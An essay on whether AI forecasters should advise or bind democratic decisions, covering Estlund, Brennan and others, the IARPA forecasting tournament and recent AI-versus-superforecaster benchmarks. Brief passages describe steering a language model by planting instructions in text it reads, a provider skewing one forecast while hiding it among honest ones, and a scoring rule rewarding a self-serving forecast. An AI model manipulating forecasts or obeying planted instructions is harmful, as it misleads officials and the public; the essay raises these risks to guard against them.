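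In Estlund's view, Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes fails the test even if education does make people better judges of policy. Educated people also share other traits, some of which may do as much harm as the education does good. Americans with college degrees, for example, were once overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian. A reasonable person could suspect that such a group had biases nobody had thought to check for and would make worse decisions than the whole population. Anyone with fewer votes can ask "why them and not me?", and no answer would be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Majority rule avoids the question because it gives everyone an equal vote.

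This is known as the demographic objection, and it can apply to forecasters too. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens argue that selecting voters by their observed competence will often be biased. A tournament score also measures observed competence, so if the ministry filled a panel with top scorers, it might get mostly people with free time and an interest in tournament questions.

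### Better than a coin flip

Even if expertise can't justify authority, Estlund doesn't think democracy binds people merely because it is fair and gives everyone an equal say. Flipping a coin between two policies is just as fair, since everyone has the same zero chance of changing the result, and it is far cheaper than an election, but hardly anyone would feel bound by laws chosen that way. He suggests that people want a procedure to take account of their views because they expect those views to be more intelligent than a random choice.

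His middle way is epistemic proceduralism, the theory that a democratic law binds people because it came from a procedure that tends to reach correct decisions. Within limits, the law binds them even when it is mistaken. The procedure must do better than chance and be the most accurate of those that all qualified points of view could accept, but it need not be the most accurate one imaginable.

Estlund's model is the jury trial. If a jury acquits a guilty man, his neighbours still may not punish him, and if it convicts an innocent one, the jailer may not release him. Verdicts would not have this force if jurors decided by drawing lots, because it depends partly on testimony, cross-examination and joint deliberation making trials fairly good at separating the guilty from the innocent.

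Estlund also has to explain why people who never agreed to the procedure must obey it. He argues that refusing consent to someone's authority has no effect when the refusal would be wrong. Suppose a friend who has recently helped you a lot asks you to clean his garage under his direction. Estlund holds that if it would be wrong to refuse, you are already under the friend's direction. Most people would probably say that you owe the friend some help, but that is not quite the same as owing him obedience. The argument is more persuasive for courts, because everyone needs a justice system and it works only if people are committed to obeying it. Estlund thinks the same is true of democratic government.

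Estlund declines to base epistemic proceduralism on Condorcet's jury theorem, though it might seem a natural fit. Political choices often have more than two options, and even if voters choose well between the last two, a better one may already have been eliminated. Voters also have to beat chance by a real margin, and a larger one than his own example allows. If a thousand voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right only about 73% of the time, well short of the near-certainty he describes. Above all, he doubts that voters always beat chance. People have systematic views, so in a racist or sexist society the majority could easily do worse than chance on questions involving race or sex. Epistemic proceduralism requires only that people who reason together about justice do better than chance, which is much less than the theorem promises.

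An accurate forecaster fits into this theory as a source of evidence. If a cabinet makes better decisions with a published AI forecast, and people find this procedure just as acceptable as deciding without one, Estlund's standard favours using the forecast, because the standard picks the most accurate of the acceptable procedures. A rule that closed schools whenever the forecast reached 60% might produce even better decisions, but its accuracy could not justify it unless people also found it acceptable.

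### Incompetence as a disqualification

Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, agrees that knowing best does not entitle anyone to rule. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) argues that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling. A jury might ignore the trial and convict anyway, or convict a man for being a Muslim. No court should enforce such a verdict, even if the defendant is guilty. Brennan's competence principle applies the same standard to every high-stakes decision that some people force on others, so competent people must make it, and make it competently. He thinks universal suffrage violates the principle, and considers a voter exam as a remedy.

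People who reject an exam for voters might still accept what the principle implies for ministries. Brennan imagines a doctor who asks a witchdoctor for advice and prescribes a drug because its name appeared in alphabet soup. The doctor has done wrong even if the drug turns out to be the right one. A minister who closes schools on a hunch, without reading a far more accurate forecast, is in a similar position. On this view, officials would have a duty to consult the AI forecaster or explain why they had not, but the forecaster would not rule anyone.

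The same principle also counts against letting the forecaster decide. Brennan insists that every single decision must be competent, so a jury's good record in other trials does not excuse convicting a man carelessly. Likewise, a good average Brier score does not justify closing a school because of one badly reasoned forecast, since the average shows only that the system usually does better.

Brennan concedes that a voters' exam would fail Estlund's test, because reasonable people would disagree about where to draw the line between competent and incompetent. But he argues that universal suffrage is even more unjust. In a later paper, *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, he adds that some forms of epistocracy escape the demographic objection.

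Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another philosopher, argues that an objection should not count if it applies equally to every alternative. Educated voters may have undetected biases, but so may the whole electorate, and a country has to use some voting scheme. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility that an AI forecaster has hidden biases is no reason to prefer a panel of professors, who may have them too. Evidence of bias, however, is a good objection to a forecaster. The three models that Spiro tested, for instance, tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, although the ministry could correct for an error it knows about.

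Lippert-Rasmussen also points out that epistocracy comes in degrees. Judges' votes might carry extra weight on criminal justice and teachers' votes on schools, so that everyone would have more say on some issues and less on others. Giving someone authority over only one kind of factual question would be one of the mildest forms.

Even so, he does not conclude that experts should rule wherever everyone can identify them. People may try harder to carry out decisions they helped to make, so a worse decision by the public can have better results than the experts' best one. Suppose that closing schools at the ideal moment would prevent 100,000 infections if every family kept its children apart, but only 60% of families do so when a machine gives the order. The closure then prevents 60,000 infections. If parliament closes the schools a week late, full cooperation would prevent only 80,000 infections,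 but 90% cooperation would still prevent 72,000. These figures are invented, and experiments would be needed to find out whether people really cooperate less with a machine.

### What the many know

Some philosophers doubt that a knowledgeable few would decide better. Hélène Landemore argues that democracy's great advantage is that its citizens think in many different ways, which helps when nobody knows what problems are coming. Elizabeth Anderson also defends democracy for what it helps people find out. Public discussion can reveal how a policy affects people in very different situations, such as a parent on night shifts whom the designers of an epidemic model never considered.

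Experiments suggest that discussion helps people reason. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, about 15% of people find the answer alone, and up to 80% find it after discussing it in a group. But anyone can recognise the right answer to that puzzle once somebody explains it, which isn't possible with a forecast before the event. On questions whose answers can later be checked, the ForecastBench scores are evidence against relying on ordinary people, at least when they forecast separately. The case for relying on many people is more plausible when the task is to find questions the ministry has failed to ask.

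Anderson also criticises Estlund for neglecting the value of equality and self-government. If these matter for their own sake, a country that handed its decisions to a flawless forecaster would lose something even if every decision improved.

Fabienne Peter sees a dilemma for anyone who defends democracy by its accuracy. Suppose a town must decide whether to build a bridge, and the only open question is whether the bridge would be stable. If the town's engineer knows the answer, a vote is pointless and possibly dangerous. If nobody has such knowledge, nobody can show that voting finds the right answer, so the case for a vote has to rest on something other than accuracy. Peter concludes that people with clear authority on a question should decide it, leaving the rest to democratic procedures.

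An AI forecaster with a good record is rather like the engineer when it estimates the chance of an outbreak, and it would be silly to hold a referendum on that probability. But the bridge example works because only one question is open. A ministry considering whether to close schools also has to weigh old people's lives against children's education, and neither an engineer nor a forecaster has clear authority on that.

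Cristina Lafont argues that people who defend democracy by its accuracy are essentially committed to epistocracy and only contingently to democracy, so they would have to switch if a benevolent dictator got better results. She also objects to blind deference, which would require citizens to go along with decisions they cannot influence. Relying on a forecaster with a public record is not wholly blind, because anyone can watch its score and stop relying on it when the score falls, much as people do with weather forecasts. But if their children's school closes because of the forecast, parents who can only watch the score cannot contest the closure itself and can at most ask the ministry to change forecasters.

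### Does a public record remove the reasonable objection?

Estlund's case against rule by the wise depends on reasonable doubt about who the wise are. He grants that handing the right issues to the right experts would produce better decisions. The difficulty, in a line Brennan quotes, is "knowing, and publicly justifying, which experts to rely on for which issues". An AI forecaster seems to solve this problem, because anyone can set the questions and the scoring rule beforehand and then see whose forecasts were closest. Someone who asks "why them and not me?" can enter the same tournament and compare scores. Rival religions have no such test that both sides would accept.

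Supporters of the forecaster could also borrow an argument from Estlund. He proposes judging democracies by how well they avoid what any reasonable person would call a disaster, such as famine or genocide, and inferring from this how well they decide more controversial matters. If that inference is acceptable for democracies, it's hard to see why we can't similarly infer a forecaster's accuracy on unresolved questions from their record on resolved ones.

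Past accuracy is a better guide to future accuracy when the new questions closely resemble the old ones, but forecasters have hardly any record on the rare events that governments worry about most. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a severe pandemic at 1% and another at 3%, the difference could triple what a government ought to spend on preparing. Yet a century without such a pandemic would favour the lower figure by odds of only about eight to one. The forecasters could build a record faster by covering a hundred unrelated dangers at once, but the government would then have to assume that skill at forecasting floods and bank failures carries over to pandemics, which a reasonable person might doubt.

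Giving a forecast authority also undermines the record that justified the authority. Suppose the ministry closes schools whenever the forecast reaches 60%, and that the chance of an outbreak is 70% if they stay open and 10% if they close. Any forecast of 60% or more closes the schools and makes the true chance 10%, while any lower forecast keeps them open and makes it 70%, so no forecast can be accurate. A forecaster that minimizes its expected Brier score would answer just under 60%, for an expected penalty of about 0.22, because any answer from 60% upwards has an expected penalty of at least 0.34. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards a forecast that keeps the schools open. The ministry could instead ask for the chance of an outbreak under each policy, as required by futarchy, a proposal to let forecasts choose policy. But it would see the outcome of only the policy it chose.

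A good record can therefore remove the reasonable objection only for questions that resolve soon, arise often and don't depend much on how the government responds, such as how many beds a hospital will need next week. It doesn't cover judgments about how much a lost term at school matters, or whether to forecast hospital admissions but not loneliness.

Even for hospital beds, someone would need to authorise the forecaster. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a form of rule by the knowledgeable that is not open to the disagreement or demographic objections. A parliament could apply this idea by appointing a forecaster by law for a stated range of questions and keeping the power to dismiss it. Citizens who distrusted the scores could then vote against the representatives who relied on them.

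### Who controls the forecaster

Forecasts can also be used to exercise power. Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on the subject, as saying that you can be certain where someone will be tomorrow only if you put them there. He is uneasy that the world's most powerful companies control the systems that may soon forecast very accurately. Véliz's point seems strongest for predictions about people the forecaster can influence. A company can't easily cause an influenza outbreak to improve its record, and exaggerating the danger would lower its public score.

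But the penalty is too small to prevent selective cheating. Suppose the true chance of an outbreak is 30%, the ministry buys vaccine above 35%, and the company behind the forecaster reports 40% because it also owns a stake in a vaccine maker. One winter's outcome couldn't expose the lie, because roughly a hundred similar questions would have to resolve before the gap between 30% and 40% could be distinguished from chance. The company could answer all its other questions honestly, and its excellent average would then help hide the false forecast.

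Outsiders might also tamper with the forecast. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, warn that when the stakes are high, people will have an incentive to steer a language model, for instance by planting instructions in the text it reads. They also argue that people should hold such a system to a higher standard than a human official, because different officials' biases are likely to cancel out over many cases, while one model can repeat the same bias in every case. If several governments relied on one company's model, the company could influence all of them without holding public office.

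Using several providers whose models normally agree would make tampering easier to spot, even if the models share too many mistakes to improve the forecast much. If three models put the chance of an outbreak near 30% and the fourth puts it at 40%, the ministry knows which company to question. This works only if the providers are really separate and each publishes its forecast and model version before the event.

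### Advice and binding decisions

Most philosophers who have written about AI in democratic decisions think it should inform those decisions but not make them. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss systems that summarise what a population wants, and ask why a good enough one should not replace voting, as a computer does in a 1955 Isaac Asimov story after interviewing one citizen. They reply that everyone can see how votes add up, but nobody can see how a language model weighs what it reads, and that a language model cannot be answerable for its choices. If people came to regard it as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to resist it. They conclude that making its output binding would be "profoundly disempowering".

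Part of Revel and Pénigaud's argument applies less to forecasts. They hold that no procedure-independent standard exists for what a people collectively wants, so nobody can check the machine's summary against the truth. Outbreak forecasts can be checked against what happens, and people can sensibly trust an instrument that has been checked, such as a thermometer, without knowing how it works. But their point about accountability applies fully to forecasts. Parents whose school has closed cannot hold a forecaster responsible, and under a binding rule the minister can say that she had no choice.

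Lazar and Manuali want to keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, mainly because people who lose need a reason to accept the result. A vote gives them one because it is a simple procedure that treats everyone alike. If a language model decides, they cannot inspect or reproduce its reasoning, or be sure that nobody interfered. Lazar and Manuali argue that procedures for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and that majority voting with some constitutional protections meets these requirements. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where a model could help citizens find information or follow an argument in a language they read badly.

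The best reply to them is that advice can improve a decision without settling it. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) argues that language models could advise democratic assemblies better than human experts do. The models are available at any hour and will explain a finding as often and as simply as a member likes. They also have no career to advance or industry to please, though Špecián warns that their training still gives them values of their own. He thinks their mistakes would be manageable because members would still debate and vote, which also protects against bad human advice. He suggests that rival models could debate each other and offer dissenting opinions. He does not want assemblies to judge advice by accuracy alone, because any adviser has to choose what to emphasise.

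His proposal is compatible with much of what Lazar and Manuali say, since the assembly still settles its own conflicts. Habit is a greater threat to it. If an assembly has followed the forecast forty times and it has usually been right, a member who rejects it the next time takes a personal risk, while one who accepts it takes almost none. The forecast may then become binding in practice without any law making it so.

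Even when the advice is good, an institution may lose something if its own staff stop forecasting. Harford compares this to having a chatbot write an essay. The essay may be excellent, but the person who typed the prompt hasn't thought the subject through. But most people who use forecasts have never helped make them, and nobody expects a sailor to work out tomorrow's wind for herself. The ministry can probably just accept a forecast of how many hospital beds it will need next week. For a school closure, it could ask its officials to write down their own estimates before they see the machine's, and then argue about the difference. If the machine is the better forecaster, this may not improve the final estimate. But the officials will have to defend the closure to parents, and they will do that better after defending their own estimates to each other.

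## The US intelligence forecasting tournament, 2011 to 2015

A public record can give a forecaster standing only if somebody sets the questions, keeps the scores and finds competitors. From 2011 to 2015 the US government did this for forecasts of world events through the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* describes the programme's goal as finding better ways to "elicit, weight, and combine the judgments of many intelligence analysts". The winning team succeeded partly by giving some people far more influence than others. The agencies then hardly used the kind of forecast the programme had developed.

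### How the tournament worked

Five university-based teams recruited volunteers, collected their probability estimates and combined them into daily forecasts. The tournament had four seasons of about nine months each, and the intelligence agencies chose the questions. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Most questions had two possible answers, but some had three to five. For a few conditional questions, volunteers estimated how likely an outcome was under each of two circumstances. In the first two years a question stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could revise their forecasts until it closed.

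IARPA used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always said 50% on yes-or-no questions scored 0.50 instead of the 0.25 they would get on the 0-to-1 scale. IARPA averaged scores over all the days a question was open, so forecasters who were right early scored better than those who were right late.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. Its benchmark was the simple average of forecasts from a control group of volunteers, whom the project had randomly assigned to work alone without training. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues reported that the project's best method beat this average by 60% and the other teams by 40%. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year, and the project competed against control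 groups for the last two seasons.

### What made the forecasts better

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the first two years of the project's experiments on its volunteers. They randomly assigned some volunteers to 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. They also randomly assigned people to work alone, trade on a prediction market, or join a team that discussed the questions online. After the first year, they picked the top 2% of forecasters (60 people), named them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12.

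Here are the average scores in the second year, on the scale from 0 to 2, for forecasts made at different stages of a question:

| Volunteers | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

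In the middle weeks, training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8%. Teamwork without training reduced error by 18%, and teamwork with training reduced it by 28%. Participants were randomly assigned to these conditions, so the training and teamwork probably caused the gains.

The superforecasters' error was about half that of untrained people working alone. The project had chosen them for their scores, so the gap combines talent with the effects of good teammates and a flattering title. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues said they did not know how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same title. Luck explains little of the gap, since the superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average in their second year.

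Better methods did not always help. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly before the end of 2011. The best forecasters first put the chance at about 20% and then gradually lowered it. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

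According to Tetlock and colleagues, recruitment, training and better working conditions each improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and the formula for combining forecasts improved it by another 35% over a plain average.

### How the project combined forecasts

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) sets out the formula. Suppose four people forecast the chance that a prime minister will resign by the new year. Ana has an excellent record and said 80% yesterday. Ben and Chloe have middling records and said 60% and 40% this week. Dev said 20% two months ago and has not looked at the question since. The plain average of their forecasts is 50%.

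1. Drop the old forecasts. Without Dev's, the average rises to 60%. In the fourth season the project kept only about the most recent 20% of the forecasts from its ordinary teams.
2. Weight people by their records. If Ana counts four times as much as Ben or Chloe, the average is (4 × 80 + 60 + 40)/6, or 70%. The real weights were more unequal. The most accurate person in the ordinary teams counted about 16 times as much as the median one, and the best superforecaster about 13 times as much as the median superforecaster.
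3. Extremise, which means pushing the average away from 50%. The formula is pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where p is the average and a is a number greater than 1. If a is 2, then 0.70 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. In the fourth season the project set a at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters.

Equal weights would have given 50%, while the project's rule gives 84%. If the prime minister resigns, the rule gets a modern Brier score of 0.02, far better than the 0.25 from equal weights. If she stays, the rule scores 0.71, which is far worse. The project therefore needed evidence that its adjustments were usually right, and it estimated all the settings from earlier seasons' questions. It did not use the log-odds weights that are best for independent voters of known competence.

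Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give a good justification for extremising in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One reason is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but could be 50 points too low, so the average comes out too low. The other reason is that sensible people keep their forecasts closer to 50% when they know they are missing information. Suppose three people each have a different piece of evidence that makes an event 3 to 2 on, so each says 60%. Someone with all three pieces could multiply the odds to get 27 to 8, or 77%, but the average is still 60%.

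The second reason depends on people knowing different things. If three AI models say 60% after reading the same articles, their agreement adds very little, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. Baron and colleagues found cases in which the best value of *a* was below 1, which moves the average towards 50%. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on a forecasting forum, objects that *a* is another number somebody has to choose. That matters if a threshold triggers a decision, because an official who could set *a* could turn 70% into 84% and close the schools. Nobody in the example gave a figure as high as 84%, so no forecaster could defend it as her own opinion.

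A simpler rule may be nearly as good if an institution chooses its forecasters well. Atanasov and colleagues found that on the 136 questions of the fourth season, small crowds of superforecasters were about 21% more accurate than ordinary crowds three times their size. A plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts had a 15% lower Brier score than the full formula applied to ordinary teams. A ministry could therefore pick its panel by past scores and weight their forecasts equally, which would be much easier to explain to the public than a 16-fold weight.

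### Who had less say, and who had none

The project deliberately gave some forecasters more weight than others. In Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, Pavel Atanasov explained that the weights amplified skilled forecasters and "lowered the voices of the less skilled". People with low weights had little reason to complain, because they had volunteered, could see their own scores, and could gain influence by forecasting better. No decision that affected them depended on the combined forecast.

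But some of the weight depended on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, which is harder to defend because people can improve their forecasting records far more easily than their intelligence test scores. Atanasov and colleagues describe the weights other than accuracy as secondary, so the project could probably have dropped the test scores with little loss of accuracy.

People who could not enter had a better objection. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. In the first two years, 83% of them were men and 76% were US citizens. Tetlock's earlier research on experts had found that education, experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with accuracy. That does not prove that people without degrees would have forecast as well, but the tournament would have been an ideal way to find out if the project had let them enter.

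The project recruited its forecasters through alumni associations and science blogs. This was defensible for a research programme, since IARPA did not owe anyone a place in it. A health ministry would find it harder to justify recruiting this way, because its forecasts would affect people who had no chance to join.

### The claim that volunteers beat analysts with secrets

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. The claim spread widely and made the case for superforecasters seem almost indisputable.

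The main evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. It used 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 that also appeared on the intelligence agencies' prediction market, where analysts traded on a classified network. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than that market. But that method pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that still promotes superforecasting, acknowledged in a correction to their website. No data exist on whether individual superforecasters beat individual analysts. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so he can't have relied on the full results.

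Yagudin and colleagues at the consultancy Arb concluded in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that part of the gap came from how each side combined its forecasts. Volunteers trading on the project's market did about as well as analysts trading on theirs, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team had also picked the best of many methods after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. Nobody knows how often the analysts were forecasting on their own subjects. Even so, Atanasov and colleagues repeated the stronger claim in 2024.

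It is still impressive that volunteers using public information and a good formula beat analysts who had secret information and traded in a thin market. The result suggests the agencies could have improved their forecasts without replacing anyone, by applying the formula to their own analysts' forecasts.

### An internal market that hardly anyone used

The agencies' market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, opened in 2010. Analysts traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. A price of 0.60 for a contract that paid one point if an event happened implied a chance of about 60%. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, estimate that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on it.

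Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with 41 intelligence reports and found that the market was more accurate. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so readers had to turn them into probabilities. Yagudin and colleagues note that the average Brier score of these translated forecasts ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, depending on who translated them. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the market's forecasters had chosen to take part, got clear feedback and could update their forecasts. The market was probably more accurate, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

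The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, at first took over the prediction market, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that running a finished system was outside its research mission, and the market's funding ran out in 2020 despite its accuracy. One official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports in all the time it ran. None of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use forecasts from polls like the Good Judgment Project's in a finished report.

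Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how to make such projects permanent, and sorted their answers by obstacle. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews. No office had the job of using the forecasts, and as one official said, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Another thought middle managers feared a lasting record of their mistakes. Decision makers' lack of interest came up in 56%, and doubt or ignorance about the market's accuracy in 48%. One analyst had assumed that the people using it were bored colleagues without "an actual job". Only 8% mentioned a lack of transparency, but when asked what should accompany a forecast, many wanted to know how it was made and who had taken part.

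The researchers found many of the interviewees through their own contacts, and all the interviewees knew the forecasting tools. An answer counted towards an obstacle if any one researcher thought it fitted. So the percentages are a rough guide to what informed people believe went wrong.

Some officials reasonably questioned how useful the forecasts were. One said that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true of some choices, but a ministry whose break-even point is 30% would buy vaccine at 40% and not at 20%. Avoiding numbers can also mislead people. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The US military chiefs thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair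 chance". He apparently took this to mean better odds than that, and the invasion was a disaster.

Accuracy also carries little weight in an organisation that does not measure it. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, wrote that the US intelligence community did not systematically check how its estimates turned out. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many of its members resisted scientific measurement and preferred to judge analysis by critical review. Rival reports therefore had no accuracy record to compare with the market's.

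No law or senior official obliged anyone to take notice of the market. Many interviewees thought a powerful sponsor would have changed that, for example by asking to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing. 60% supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. The requirement still seems better than letting analysts ignore the forecast or making them follow it, because they would keep their own judgement but have to give reasons.

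### What people gained by taking part

The tournament may also have changed the people in it. Tetlock and colleagues hoped that tournaments would make political opponents more moderate. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance that a policy will cause a war loses points if there is no war, and so has a reason to consider what the other side knows, unlike a pundit, who can say that the policy "might" cause a war and never be wrong. Mellers, Tetlock and the psychologist Hal Arkes later tested this, and Harford cites their finding on polarisation in defence of tournaments. He presumes that the effect occurs because good forecasting requires an open mind.

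This is encouraging, but the effect would be small across a whole country unless far more people took part. The project's first season began with 2,246 volunteers, all of whom had degrees and enough interest in world politics to take two hours of tests. People who dislike puzzles might not respond the same way. Moderate opinions are also not always better, though learning to say how sure you are seems unlikely to do harm.

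Now that AI forecasters score about as well as superforecasters, a government could do without the volunteers and lose little accuracy. But people who only read a machine's forecasts don't test their own opinions. The country would also gradually run out of people with forecasting records, who are well placed to notice when a machine's forecast looks odd. And people who have competed and lost can see why the best forecaster gets more weight, which others have to take on trust.

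Keeping people involved doesn't have to cost much. In the first season, the Good Judgment Project gave a $150 gift certificate to each volunteer who made at least 25 forecasts. Even if all 2,246 volunteers had qualified, the certificates would have cost about $337,000, not counting pay for the researchers who ran the project.

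## AI forecasters against human experts in tournaments, 2024 to 2026

All the forecasters in the IARPA tournament were people. Since 2024, two public contests have tested AI forecasters against skilled humans. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. FutureEval is a series of seasonal tournaments on Metaculus in which bots compete for prizes. A team of the site's best forecasters, called Pros, answers some of the same questions. The AI systems lost clearly in both contests at first, but by the summer of 2026 they were doing about as well as the humans. People still dispute whether that would justify a health ministry replacing its human panel.

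### How an AI forecaster works

The simplest bots on Metaculus are dozens that it runs itself, all with the same prompt of about 30 lines but with different language models. Each bot searches the news and adds a summary to the prompt. The prompt tells the model to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no. It also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly. The bot asks for a probability five times and combines the answers. In early 2025 a bot of this kind won the tournament. By spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the best of them came 18th out of 173.

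More elaborate bots do more research and more checking. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater, which works in four steps:

1. Ten copies of an AI agent research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches and can use what it finds to decide what to look up next.
2. The program averages their ten probabilities.
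3. A supervisor agent reads the reasoning of all ten and looks for disagreements, such as how often similar events have happened before. It searches for the answers and proposes a new forecast, which replaces the average only if the supervisor reports high confidence in it.
4. The program pushes the result away from 50% with the formula that the Good Judgment Project used, setting *a* at √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%.

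Here are the Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of ten runs, without search | 0.123 |
| One run, with search | 0.118 |
| Average of ten runs, with search | 0.114 |
| Ten runs and the supervisor | 0.113 |
| Complete system | 0.108 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.111 |
| General public (median) | 0.145 |

The last step, a one-line arithmetic correction, helped more than averaging or the supervisor did. Alur and colleagues think it works because language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, so a model might give 60% when the right answer is 85%. They also applied the correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that worked best for them, and their system still did better.

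The supervisor helps only because it searches for information. When the researchers had a model read the ten forecasts and write its own without searching, it did worse than the plain average (0.117) because it gave outliers too much weight. Search matters even more on live questions. On 64 prediction markets still open when the system made its forecasts, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, and the latter is worse than always forecasting 50%.

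Cassi AI, whose system led ForecastBench in July 2026, uses a similar design. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how the system first breaks a question into sub-questions and search queries. For a question about whether there will be a large influenza outbreak this winter, the sub-questions might include how well the current vaccine matches the new strain. The system then collects recent articles and discards the irrelevant ones. Several models make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and chooses a final number.

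Tests on past events can overstate the accuracy of such systems, because a search engine may return an article that gives away the result. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results did so. When they counted the system's forecast as 50% on every question with several suspicious results, its score worsened by only about half a percent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model may have learned the result in training, which is the leak Spiro tried to screen out. Contests about events that have not happened yet avoid both problems.

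People still make many of the choices that go into AI forecasts. *Programming Prescience* (2026) studies building forecasting bots as a new kind of human work, which includes designing how a bot does its research and checking how well it performs. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most of the winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust them afterwards and cap them at a minimum and a maximum. Their makers also used an average of 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for others. One maker lost about $500 in prize money to a bug that affected only a rare question format. If a ministry bought a forecasting bot, it would also be adopting its maker's design choices, and the public could reasonably ask to see them.

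Making a bot's code public may not reduce its accuracy much. The bot that won in spring 2026 is not open source, but one whose code anyone can copy came 11th out of 173, and Metaculus reports that an open-source bot won the tournament in the second quarter of 2025. However, such bots usually call private language models, so outsiders can check the code but not the model, which is the main component.

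### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regular data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data.

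Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one ForecastBench round, on 21 July 2024. To make their scores comparable with those of AI systems answering later rounds, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from all entrants' scores, adjusting for each entrant's skill.

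Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a post on a forecasting forum, works through the superforecasters' result on the 57 resolved market questions. Their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, which was 0.077 in August 2026, to give 0.060. It then takes the square root, 0.244, and converts it to the benchmark's 100-point scale, which gives the superforecasters a score of 75.6.

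In April, the same forecasts had earned the superforecasters a score of 80.3. The newer questions were harder, which raised the average that ForecastBench adds back. This does not affect the rankings, since everyone's score shifts on the same basis, but it could mislead an official who compared an AI's August score with the superforecasters' April score.

### The claim of parity

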